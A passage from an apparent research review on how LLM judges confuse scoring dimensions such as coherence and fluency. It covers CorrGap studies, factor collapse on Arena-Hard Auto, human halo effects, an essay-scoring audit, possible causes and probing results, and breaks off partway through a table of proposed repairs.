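Seven open models each judged texts in three frameworks. In G-Eval the model only gives a score, in Analyze-Rate it writes an analysis first, and in Debate a grader and a critic argue before the score. Three more models, including two small versions of GPT-5.4, used only Analyze-Rate, for a total of 24 combinations of model and framework. On SummEval, 22 of the 24 had a significant CorrGap on all four dimensions, and the other two had one on three dimensions. Whenever a gap was significant, the judge was less accurate on the high-variance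 texts, as the theory predicts.

These are the SummEval results for all ten models with Analyze-Rate, averaged over the four dimensions:

| Judge | Kendall's tau with people's scores (× 100) | CorrGap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.8 | 25.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 42.2 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 41.8 | 25.3 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 36.7 | 28.5 |
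| M-Prometheus 14B | 28.9 | 20.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.7 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47.6 | 20.3 |

GPT-5.4-mini had the highest correlation and the lowest CorrGap in this group, but its gap of 20.3 is still large. Its correlation with people's scores was, on average, about 0.2 lower when a summary's qualities diverged. M-Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, had almost the same CorrGap but was the least accurate of the ten, so its low gap does not indicate quality.

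Larger models usually had higher correlations, but their CorrGap was not reliably lower. Averaged over all four datasets with Analyze-Rate, CorrGap rose from 16.6 to 18.3 between the smaller and larger Llama models. It fell from 18.7 to 16.4 for Qwen and only from 16.8 to 16.1 for Gemma.

Li and Chaturvedi also calculate an overall score for accuracy and independence by averaging the correlation and 100 minus CorrGap. GPT-5.4-mini came first with 64.1, and the weakest combination got 53.3. This scale is misleadingly generous because a judge that gave random scores would get close to 50.

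Averaged over all 24 combinations, CorrGap was 23.5 on SummEval and 20.2 on OpinSummEval, but only 12.2 on Topical-Chat and 11.2 on Hanna. A smaller share of the gaps was significant outside SummEval. On Hanna, no combination had a significant gap on all six dimensions, and on Topical-Chat only one had them on all four. On OpinSummEval, fewer than half of the gaps were significant despite their size, probably because the dataset has only 140 summaries. The figures for coherence vary a good deal too. With Analyze-Rate, the average CorrGap of the larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models was:

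| Dataset | CorrGap for coherence |
|---|---|
| SummEval | 31.8 |
| Topical-Chat | 13.9 |
| OpinSummEval | 12.8 |
| Hanna | 5.4 |

On SummEval, coherence and fluency (34.2) had larger gaps than relevance (22.4) and consistency (20.5). Judges may therefore be unusually bad at separating coherence from the other dimensions on the dataset researchers use most to study coherence scores. But CorrGap can't show whether fluency distorts the coherence score, because it compares coherence with the average of the other three dimensions. Relevance or consistency could equally be the cause. A perturbation test is better at finding the source.

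On SummEval and Hanna, dependence was generally stronger among texts with high human scores on the target dimension. For Llama 3.3 70B with Analyze-Rate on SummEval, CorrGap was 10.6 for summaries with scores up to 3 and 32.2 for those with scores above 3. On Topical-Chat, dependence was mostly stronger among texts with low scores.

### Could CorrGap be wrong?

A good measure of dependence should give a low value to a judge that is independent by design. Li and Chaturvedi chose FActScore, a method that splits a text into small factual claims and calculates the share that the source supports. It never looks at how the sentences fit together, so coherence and fluency should hardly affect it. They used it to score consistency on SummEval and compared it with an ordinary Analyze-Rate judge:

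| Model | CorrGap, FActScore | CorrGap, Analyze-Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.9 | 20.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.0 | 22.4 |

None of the FActScore gaps was significant, and all the Analyze-Rate gaps were. When Li and Chaturvedi left out the split within each human score, two of the FActScore gaps wrongly became significant.

The comparison is encouraging, but it covers only one dimension. There is no equivalent check for coherence because nobody has a coherence judge that is independent by design. The comparison also includes only the gaps, not FActScore's correlation with people's scores. If that correlation was low, it would explain the small gap, and the result would be less encouraging.

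In a second check, Li and Chaturvedi created artificial scores by changing human scores by up to one point at random. They then replaced some of these with scores that rose when the other dimensions were better than the target and fell when they weren't. The average p-value fell below 0.05 when a third of the scores had this dependence, except on OpinSummEval. With only random changes, the average was about 0.24, but it should be near 0.5 for a well-calibrated test, so the permutation test may find dependence somewhat too easily. This matters most for borderline results on the smaller datasets. The SummEval gaps are so large and consistent that they probably aren't due to chance.

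Errors in the human scores could be a bigger problem. If the experts mistakenly score a summary's coherence too high, its coherence will seem better than its other qualities, and the summary is more likely to end up in the high-variance group. That group could therefore contain more human errors, and even a judge that kept the dimensions apart would agree with the scores less often. To check for this, Li and Chaturvedi measured how well the annotators agreed with one another in each group. Agreement was similar, which makes random error an unlikely explanation. The FActScore result also counts against it, since the same errors in the consistency scores should have produced a gap there too.

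Similar agreement doesn't rule out errors that the annotators share. If all three experts let good grammar raise their coherence scores, they would agree with one another and all be wrong. A judge that made the same error would then seem more accurate than it is. SummEval's experts also saw one another's ratings before they settled their final scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence that each of them was right.

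### Factor collapse on Arena-Hard Auto

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) looked for confusion between criteria without using human scores. Their paper, *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studies Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot requests in which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. Under their rubric, the judge gives separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then an overall verdict, with instructions not to mix the criteria. Coherence and fluency aren't among them, so this is evidence about the general problem and not about that pair.

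For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse. In statistics, a factor is an underlying quantity that explains why several scores rise and fall together. Scores on five separate criteria should need several factors to explain them. If one factor is nearly enough, an answer's style score predicts its correctness score, and the other scores add little information.

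The correlations somewhat exaggerate the confusion, because the answers came from models of very different ability, from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4. Even a careful judge would rank GPT-4's answers higher on correctness, completeness and style. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, Feuer and colleagues have several traits but no human scores for the same answers, so they can't tell how much of the 0.93 comes from real differences between the texts.

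They also tested whether scoring all the criteria in one response causes the collapse. When the judge scored some criteria one at a time, the scores changed a lot, but the models' ranking stayed much the same.

Their other measure, schematic adherence, tests whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own scores on the criteria. With *o* for the overall verdict and *f*₁ to *f*₅ for the five scores, they fit the equation

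*o* = β₀ + β₁*f*₁ + β₂*f*₂ + β₃*f*₃ + β₄*f*₄ + β₅*f*₅ + error

where each β is the weight that best fits the verdicts. A second version adds squares and products of the scores, in case the criteria combine in a more complicated way. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two R² values, R² being the share of the variation in verdicts that the equation explains. The rest is unexplained:

| Judge | Unexplained variation in overall verdicts |
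|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

In the worst case, DeepSeek's criterion scores explained less than a tenth of the variation in its overall verdicts, so a developer would learn very little from them about why one answer won.

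Some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate. The judge is prompted to weight the criteria differently depending on the request, so correctness might matter most for a programming question and style for a poem. An equation with one set of weights for all 500 requests can't fully capture that. For DeepSeek without reasoning, the software also failed to extract a verdict in roughly 13% to 17% of cases and recorded a tie instead. These two factors could explain part of the unexplained 90%, but probably not most of it.

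The Arena-Hard Auto benchmark converts the verdicts into ratings similar to the Elo ratings used in chess. After that step, the five criteria explain 99.8% of the variation, and the final rankings look much more orderly than the verdicts they are based on.

Feuer and colleagues report high values for completeness, correctness and style on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent scores are across questions. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that a judge with a higher alpha is not necessarily more accurate, because errors that occur together can raise alpha. A judge that rewarded good style under "correctness" on every question would be very consistent, but its correctness scores would partly reflect style.

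### The judges that researchers have tested

Neither Li and Chaturvedi nor Feuer and colleagues tested a current frontier model as a judge. The newest judges in the CorrGap study are the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4, and the four on Arena-Hard Auto are older. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of essay scoring, had judges from several providers score the same essays repeatedly and tested them for halo, among other things. The audit will help show whether the problem extends beyond summaries and chatbot answers.

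Results from smaller models are a poor guide to what a frontier model would do. On SummEval, GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with human scores was about 10 points higher than GPT-5.4-nano's, but its CorrGap was only 2.3 points lower.

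## Do people keep these qualities apart?

Most checks on an automated judge treat human scores as the right answer, which works only if people distinguish coherence from fluency. Psychologists have studied for about a century how well raters separate different qualities.

### Thorndike's halo

In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, Edward L. Thorndike (1920) described ratings of employees at two large industrial companies. The ratings for intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were highly correlated, and all to about the same degree. If the raters had assessed each trait separately, some pairs should have been more closely related than others. For instance, intelligence probably has more to do with technical skill than with reliability. Thorndike concluded that raters tended to think of a man as "rather good or rather inferior" in general, and that this feeling influenced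 every rating, which psychologists call the halo effect.

*Procedures in employment psychology*, a textbook, repeats Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.64 with those for character and 0.51 with those for physique. Intelligence and physique were probably not so closely related in the cadets themselves.

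Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, list two sources of halo besides a general impression, following a 1990 paper by Fisicaro and Lance. One conspicuous feature, such as handwriting, can dominate a rater's view of the whole performance, or the rater may not properly distinguish the criteria. All three sources could link coherence to fluency. A rater might like a summary and score everything high, notice the misspellings and score everything low, or not know how the two criteria differ.

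### Real correlation and halo

Correlated ratings don't prove that raters failed to separate the qualities, because the qualities themselves may be related. Psychologists call the real relationship "true halo" and the raters' error "illusory halo". The correlation between two sets of ratings combines both.

The real correlation between qualities is difficult to separate from halo error in the ratings. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) concluded that separating them was impossible in most practical settings, and called for a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research. Ratings also don't reliably show how closely the qualities are related. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the real correlations varied widely, but the correlations between their ratings differed reliably only when the differences between the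 sets were extreme. *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error* (Solomonson and Lance, 1997) found no relation between the size of the real correlation and the size of the error. SummEval's expert scores for coherence and fluency have a correlation of 0.46, but the two qualities could be more or less closely related than that.

One remedy is to have a different rater score each criterion, so that no rater's general impression can affect two scores. This seems to reduce halo, according to a 2015 study that Eckes and Jin describe. But it costs more, and it fails if the same feature influences all the raters. For example, three people who each score a different quality might all mark down a text for its misspellings.

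Eckes and Jin tried a statistical method that uses ordinary ratings to estimate whether each rater treats the criteria as different or as one general criterion. It relies on some criteria being harder to score well on than others. Suppose most raters give lower scores for correctness than for completeness. A rater who gives about the same score for both, essay after essay, probably isn't separating them.

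They applied it to essays from TestDaF, a German language exam for international students who want to study in Germany. The raters were language specialists trained in the scoring guidelines. In the second of two datasets, 12 raters scored essays on nine criteria, and three of them may have been subject to halo. However, the model that allowed for halo fitted the data no better than the one that didn't. That model is also designed to find raters who make no distinction at all between the criteria. A rater who added a little to the coherence score for good grammar, but still found coherence harder than fluency, could easily pass as normal.

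### Criteria that already overlap

Sometimes the definitions mix the qualities before anyone starts rating. Hu and colleagues cite two studies of this problem. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, David Howcroft and colleagues (2020) showed that researchers had long used terms and definitions inconsistently, so results from different papers weren't comparable. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2022) conducted interviews for *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* and found that annotators may merge qualities that aren't clearly defined, such as fluency and grammaticality.

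*Evaluate What You Can't Evaluate* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses coherence to describe levels of fluency. The paper tested ChatGPT and several open models as judges of chatbot replies, with a ten-level scale written for each of four dimensions. The lowest level of fluency includes "poor coherence", the sixth requires that "the expression is coherent", and the seventh that it is "fluent and coherent". Coherence has its own scale, but the word also appears in the scales for consistency and relevance. Perhaps "coherent" just means intelligible in the fluency scale, but a rater would have to guess.

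The judges' prompts included these levels, and the three human annotators also used them. Both the judge and the annotators could therefore lower the fluency score of a grammatical but incoherent reply while following the instructions, and comparing their scores wouldn't reveal a mistake. The annotators agreed well with one another (0.766 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but people can agree well on a criterion that mixes two qualities.

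Hu and colleagues reprint other definitions from earlier papers, without naming the paper beside each one. One defines coherence as the quality of all the sentences collectively, "to fit together and sound natural". Fitting together is close to SummEval's definition, but sounding natural is a matter of fluency, because a sentence can sound unnatural by itself. Another definition describes readability as "how fluent the target text language is", and one of grammar requires texts to be "grammatically correct and fluent". In TestDaF, the examiners' criterion of "global impression" covers fluency, train of thought and structure, so a single score combines fluency and coherence.

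When Hu and colleagues gave annotators a definition that mixed fluency with grammaticality, the annotators changed their minds about which kinds of damage mattered. The definition affected the LLM judges less. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed more than 20 articles from the 1970s and found that even researchers studying rating errors defined and measured them inconsistently.

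### An audit of essay scoring

Whether LLM judges have more halo than people is the subject of one part of *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preprint from August 2026 by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, an independent researcher. The audit covers 2,377 essays in two languages and 12 judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen:

- 977 essays are Portuguese practice answers for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam. Each essay gets up to 200 points for each of five competencies, for a total of up to 1,000.
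- 1,400 essays are in English and come from ASAP, a public dataset from 2012. Two trained people had scored each one independently.

Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, which means fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. But nobody else can confirm the timing, because Sunkavalli controls the system that recorded it and the files went to a public registry only after the data collection.

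The measure of halo starts with a statistical model of the scores. For each competency, it estimates the odds that a judge gives an essay a certain score rather than the next one down. Apart from a small term for repeated scoring, the model is:

log odds = essay's level − judge's severity − competency's difficulty − difficulty of that step on the scale

The model gives an expected score for every essay, judge and competency. Sunkavalli subtracted it from the actual score, then calculated the correlation between these differences for each pair of competencies. The average of the ten correlations is the judge's residual halo. The expected score already accounts for the essay's level, so an essay that deserves high marks for everything shouldn't add to the residual halo.

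Imagine two judges who score four essays for grammar and argument. Their grammar scores happen to be the same. These are the leftovers, in points:

| Essay | Grammar, both judges | Argument, first judge | Argument, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20 | +10 | +10 |
| B | −10 | −20 | +20 |
| C | +10 | +20 | −20 |
| D | −20 | −10 | −10 |

When the first judge scores grammar higher than expected, it also tends to score argument higher than expected. The correlation is 0.8, a sign of a halo effect. For the second judge, the correlation is 0.

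### How the comparison with people reversed

The 12 judges had an average residual halo of 0.264 on the Portuguese essays, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. For a human comparison, Sunkavalli used two sets of ASAP essays that people had scored separately on several traits. The trained raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on set 7 and 0.26 on set 8, or 0.148 when pooled. The pre-registered rule required the judges to exceed the human figure by more than 0.10, and they narrowly did, with a difference of 0.116.

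That comparison used different essays, languages and rubrics for the judges and the people. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the judges score the ASAP essays on the same traits as the human raters, then put all their scores into one model for each set:

| Essays | Judges' residual halo | Two human raters' residual halo |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

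In this analysis, the human raters had more halo than most of the judges, even though the same raters' halo had been at most 0.26 in the first analysis.

The likely reason is how the model estimates an essay's level. At first, the level of an ASAP essay depended only on the two human raters. If both liked an essay, its level went up, and their shared impression disappeared from the leftovers. In the second analysis, 11 judges also influenced the level. If the human raters liked an essay more than the judges did, the difference now appeared in the leftovers for every trait and counted as halo. The second comparison may therefore be unfair to the human raters, because the judges outnumbered them and an impression the judges shared could be absorbed into the level.

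Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved. The second comparison was exploratory and followed an independent reviewer's criticism of the first, and Sunkavalli admits that a different result in the first might not have led to a second. The audit therefore provides no good evidence that LLM judges have more halo than trained people. It does suggest that human scores have halo too. On the Portuguese essays, the human scores had a residual halo of 0.48, higher than that of 11 of the 12 judges, although those human scores came from practice websites that don't identify the raters. The judges also gave all five scores in one response. In a smaller test, asking for each score in a separate call roughly halved halo.

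### The same judge after an update

Comparisons with people can also go out of date when a provider updates its model. The audit includes five pairs of older and newer models, which scored the same Portuguese essays:

| Older and newer model | Change in average score (out of 1,000) | Residual halo, older to newer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.15 to 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
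| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.22 to 0.22 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.25 to 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 to 0.16 |

All five changes in average score were larger than chance would explain. Halo almost doubled between the two Nova models and more than halved between the two Llama models, but Sunkavalli tested only the changes in severity and agreement for significance. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so changes to its software could have contributed to these differences.

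Scores can change a lot while their correlation with human scores barely moves, because lowering every score by the same amount doesn't affect a correlation. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, scores fell by 133 points on average, but the correlation with human scores went from 0.51 to 0.53. Across all 12 judges, the correlation stayed between 0.47 and 0.56, while average scores differed by up to 219 points.

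### When agreement rewards the wrong judge

If human scores contain halo, a developer who chooses the judge that agrees with them best may choose one that shares their error. Suppose people's "coherence" score is half coherence and half fluency, and that the two qualities vary equally and have a true correlation of 0.46. A judge that measures coherence alone, perfectly, will have a correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, while one that mixes the qualities in the same proportions as people do will reach 1.00, so a developer relying on the correlation would pick the judge that mixes them.

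More raters wouldn't solve this if they all made the same mistake, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between them.

### What a detailed definition does for people

There is also evidence that people given good definitions can keep the qualities apart. On SummEval, for example, the experts' scores for coherence and fluency were less closely correlated than GPT-4's.

The annotation study by Hu and colleagues gives more direct evidence. People's most common answers matched the expected effects of damage in 94.4% of cases. The 40 annotators worked in a company's data annotation department and had certificates in English, but little experience evaluating generated text. Each compared original and damaged texts on eight dimensions, with one definition per dimension, so a general impression of a text had plenty of opportunity to influence several answers.

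The match depended on the definition:

| Type of definition | Match, all 16 answers pooled | Match, each text decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the quality only | 76.8% | 71.7% |
| Short definition | 85.9% | 80.8% |
| Standard definition | 89.9% | 85.9% |
| Standard definition with a description of each score | 90.9% | 83.3% |
| Detailed definition | 94.4% | 87.9% |

For each combination of damage type and dimension, four people judged each of four texts, giving 16 answers. The first column shows the most common of the 16. The second takes the most common answer for each text, then the most common of those four results. The 94.4% comes from the more favourable count, but detailed definitions did best on both. They helped people much more than they helped GPT-3.5, whose scores hardly changed with the type of definition.

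Detailed definitions didn't prevent every mistake. The definition of fluency mentioned repetition, but the annotators tended not to count repetition against a text's fluency. They told Hu and colleagues that repetition was common and easy to overlook.

The 94.4% is also for the annotators' most common answer, which hides the mistakes of individual annotators. The task was easier than ordinary rating because the annotators compared two versions side by side, and these usually differed in only one kind of fault. SummEval's experts had to score a whole summary, often with several faults at once, so a general impression could influence the score much more.

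## Why does a judge use the wrong evidence?

Detailed definitions helped people tell coherence from fluency but hardly changed GPT-3.5's scores, so unclear criteria can't be the whole explanation. There are five other plausible causes, and more than one may be at work:

| Possible cause | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The judge relies on the criterion's name more than on its definition | Rewriting the definition changes little, and changing the name changes a lot |
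| The judge has a default sense of quality | The same faults lower the score when the prompt contains no criterion |
| Remarks about other qualities leak in through the written analysis | Judges that write no analysis confuse the dimensions less |
| Preference training favours likely, polished text | The same model confuses the dimensions less before that training |
| Some qualities are harder to detect | Even measures that use no criterion respond more to damaged words than to damaged order |

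### The criterion's name

Hu and colleagues tried five types of definition. The shortest just restates the criterion's name, as in "measures whether the target text is coherent" for coherence. The longest is the detailed definition from their perturbation test.

GPT-3.5's scores were nearly the same with all five versions of the criteria, so Hu and colleagues suggest that it relied mainly on each criterion's name. Still, shorter criteria made the scores for different dimensions more alike, and detailed ones made scores drop further where they should. The definition also clearly mattered for non-hallucination. This fits the explanation, because a model has probably seen the word "fluency" far more often than "non-hallucination" in training.

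However, GPT-3.5 also confused the dimensions when the prompt contained a definition and no name. The name and the definition may give the model the same information. Hu and colleagues think their definitions were close to what the model had already learned. A better test would put the definition of coherence under the name "fluency" and check whether the scores follow the name or the definition.

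Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, ran a similar comparison on more models, using 34 criteria from eight datasets with human ratings. One prompt asked for a quality score without any criterion, another gave only the criterion's name, and a third gave a full rubric with a definition and a description of each score. These are the average Pearson correlations with human scores:

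| Judge | No criterion | Name only | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

The full rubric added only 0.001 to GPT-4's correlation, while the two smallest models gained more than 0.05 and Phi-3 got worse. Definitions were more useful for unusual criteria. On one collection of short stories, with criteria such as how well a story obeys common sense, the full rubric raised the average correlation from 0.273 to 0.340.

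Experiments support the claim that definitions of the scoring criteria made little difference to the larger models of 2023 and 2024. The idea that these models relied on the criteria's names instead is an inference. It also doesn't explain why a judge scoring coherence penalises spelling, which is the main puzzle, because nothing about the word "coherence" should make it do so.

### A default sense of quality

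Hu and colleagues also left the criterion empty, or replaced it with the word "Aspect". GPT-3.5 still penalised bad grammar and contradictions. They concluded that the model penalises such flaws whenever it evaluates text, in addition to applying the stated criterion. This would explain why spelling mistakes lowered scores for many unrelated dimensions, and why telling the judge to stick to the criterion barely helped.

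The experiment is good evidence that GPT-3.5 had a default idea of quality. But any judge without a criterion needs one, and grammar and contradictions are reasonable things to include. It is harder to establish whether GPT-3.5 still used this default when the prompt specified coherence. Hu and colleagues infer that it did, because the same two kinds of damage to the text affect its judgments with and without a criterion.

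The comparison by Murugadoss and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When the prompt gave no criterion, the correlation for GPT-4's scores was 88% of what it was when the prompt gave a full rubric. For fluency in SummEval, the average correlation across judges was 0.310 with no criterion, 0.314 with only its name and 0.312 with the full rubric, so asking for fluency made almost no difference.

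Good texts tend to be good in several ways, though, so a general quality score will correlate with people's scores for almost any dimension. The default also can't be the full explanation, since naming the criterion improved the correlation for five of the six judges.

### Leaks from the written analysis

A language model writes a little at a time, and everything it has already written influences what comes next. If a judge writes an analysis before its score for coherence, any remark in the analysis can affect that score, including a remark about fluency.

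This may have happened in the example from Li and Chaturvedi in which Llama 3.3 70B criticised a summary's narrative flow while rating its relevance. The summary was about a football coach, Ze Maria, and the analysis made four points:

1. The summary includes some important information, such as his role as the club's third coach. This is about relevance.
2. It leaves out details of the timeline and the threat of relegation. This is also about relevance.
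3. It doesn't flow well. This is about coherence.
4. It omits the reason for his second sacking and the name of his replacement. This is about relevance again.

The analysis ends by attributing the reduced relevance to the omissions and doesn't mention flow again. So the third point may have lowered the score or had no effect.

In another case, the judge, Qwen3 32B, rated how well a short story matched a prompt about a woman in blue whom the narrator keeps seeing on family holidays. The analysis included complaints that the story had no clear narrative structure and jumped between disjointed events, and the judge gave it a 2. After Li and Chaturvedi had a model delete those complaints, the same judge gave the story a 3, which matched the human score.

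Stray remarks were common, but they changed few scores. Depending on the judge and the dataset, the editing model altered 46% to 96% of the analyses, and only about 3% to 16% of the scores then changed. Some of those changes may be random, because the judges' output varies from run to run. The average CorrGap for the three judges fell from 16.9 to 14.8, so most of the dependence remained.

Judges that write no analysis have the same problem. Li and Chaturvedi tested seven models with and without a written analysis, and the average CorrGap over all four datasets was 17.8 with one and 17.7 without. Llama 3.3 70B is an exception on SummEval, where its gap rose from 15.4 to 30.0 when it wrote an analysis. But its correlation with human scores also rose, from 0.26 to 0.46, so the correlation could fall further on the difficult texts.

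Leakage has better experimental support than most of the other causes, because Li and Chaturvedi removed the suspected evidence and measured the effect. Their experiment also suggests that leakage is a minor cause. Many of the stray remarks probably reflect a general impression that the judge would have formed anyway.

### A preference for likely text

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's choices between answers. People may choose polished answers for many reasons, and the model could learn to favour polish in general. Murugadoss and colleagues raise this possibility and compare the judges' scores with perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a model.

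If the model gives the *n* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each time taking the earlier words into account, then

perplexity = 1 / ⁿ√(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)

Suppose four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The perplexity is 2.8. If the last word is misspelled and its probability drops to 0.001, the perplexity rises to 11.2. (Real models work with pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.)

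Murugadoss and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each response given its task, without asking the model anything about quality. For some criteria, this agreed with people better than the judges did:

| Criterion | Perplexity | Judge, name only | Judge, full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.764 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Readability | 0.731 | 0.329 | 0.341 |
| Fluency | 0.430 | 0.314 | 0.312 |
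| Naturalness | 0.274 | 0.458 | 0.466 |
| Insightfulness | 0.266 | 0.444 | 0.339 |
| Groundedness (Llama 3 70B only) | 0.084 | 0.288 | 0.301 |

Perplexity is almost no help in judging groundedness, which is whether a reply in a conversation uses a given fact. It also did badly on step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems, where its average correlation was 0.159, compared with 0.392 for judges with a full rubric.

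For criteria about how well a text presents its content, Murugadoss and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.51 for perplexity and 0.44 for prompting. Perplexity's lead is less impressive than it looks because one criterion, harmlessness, has a correlation of 1.000 with perplexity, which real ratings almost never produce unless there are very few of them. The other six criteria in their detailed results average 0.47 for perplexity, 0.45 for judges given only the criterion's name, and 0.42 for judges given the full rubric.

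Perplexity is a decent measure of fluency, so a judge that favoured predictable text would tend to reward fluency even when scoring other qualities. But these correlations are between perplexity and people's scores, not the judges' scores for coherence. They also can't show that preference training is responsible, since a model can calculate perplexity before any such training. The scoring models that Huang and colleagues tested hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and they barely separated grammar from vocabulary.

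This cause is still mostly conjecture. Researchers could test it by using one model to score the same damaged texts before and after preference training, and checking whether spelling mistakes lower the coherence score more afterwards.

### Local and global faults

A reader can spot the misspelling "brige" in the bridge story from one word, but has to connect sentences at opposite ends of the text to notice that the bridge reopens before anyone has closed it. Perplexity has a similar bias. A misspelled word is improbable by itself, but after two sentences swap places, most words still follow naturally from the ones just before them.

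Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*. They damaged 500 passages from websites, Wikipedia and Reddit in nine ways and, as a control, paraphrased the passages without changing their meaning. They then used two methods to measure how far each change moved the whole collection away from ordinary human writing. One used perplexity according to GPT-2, a 2019 model with no preference training. The other used hidden states, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes a text, from the more recent Qwen3.5-27B.

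| Change to the passages | GPT-2 perplexity | Qwen3.5 hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 0.8 | 25.6 |
| Contradiction | 1.1 | 84.3 |
| Sentences shuffled | 7.4 | 358 |
| Words shuffled | 46.9 | 740 |

The figures are in units of the normal variation between samples of human writing, so they are easier to compare within a column than between columns. Shuffling words moved perplexity about six times as far as shuffling sentences did. Reversing cause and effect moved it even less than a harmless paraphrase did. The measurement involved no prompt, criterion or written analysis, so word prediction alone can produce the imbalance.

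The hidden states also reacted more to shuffled words than to shuffled sentences, but only about twice as much, and they reacted far more to shuffled sentences than to paraphrases. So a large recent model does register sentence order, though weaker models may register much less of it. With the same method of comparing collections, GPT-2's hidden states detected only three of the nine kinds of damage.

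These experiments are good evidence that disorder is harder to detect than damage to words. They are weaker evidence about judges, because Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared whole collections of texts and didn't ask the model to score individual ones. The researchers also prompted Qwen to consider coherence and the order of ideas, and none of the nine kinds of damage was misspelling.

### Information that doesn't reach the score

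A model's coherence score may not reflect disorder in a text even if the model's internal activity does. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a small classifier they train to predict a label from that activity.

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) used probes on stories with an inconsistency, such as the one in the title. The probes could tell coherent from incoherent stories with about 80% accuracy at the end of the sentence that caused the inconsistency, but accuracy had usually dropped sharply by the end of the story, especially in smaller models. This matters because judges normally score a text after reading all of it. The information may fade as the model reads on, or it may stay at the earlier sentence, where the model can still access it.

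*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, on reasoning problems, small models can also contain useful information even when they write poor judgements. In the largest study of this kind, *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open models on pairs of answers in which the worse answer looks better. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, but probes of the same judges matched them 84.6%.

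Part of the probes' success is due to surface features, since always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram also edited the internal activity of 41 judges as they ran, and could switch off pathways that carried biases towards length and position. This shows that surface features affect the verdicts. The other information the probes found may have no effect, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use in its decision.

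On two tasks in which the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric, the probes did no better than the judge's own scores. Most judges score coherence the same way, so they may not contain better information about it than their scores already reflect. None of these studies tried to separate coherence from fluency, which would require a probe that responds to shuffled sentences but not to misspellings.

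## Can the scoring be repaired?

The likely causes of the confusion suggest several repairs that don't change the criteria. A developer can tell the judge to ignore qualities other than the one it is scoring, score each dimension in a separate request to the model, edit the judge's analysis before it gives a score, or split a dimension into small checks.

Li and Chaturvedi compared several repairs on three open judges. They started from an ordinary judge that writes an analysis and then a score, one dimension at a time. The table gives each method's CorrGap, averaged over their four datasets. A lower value means the judge loses less accuracy on texts that are strong on some dimensions and weak on others.

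| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 18.3 | 16.1 | 16.4 |
| Instruction to ignore other dimensions | 18.6 | 16.3 | 16.1 |
| All dimensions in one call | 18.9 | 15.2 | 20.5 |
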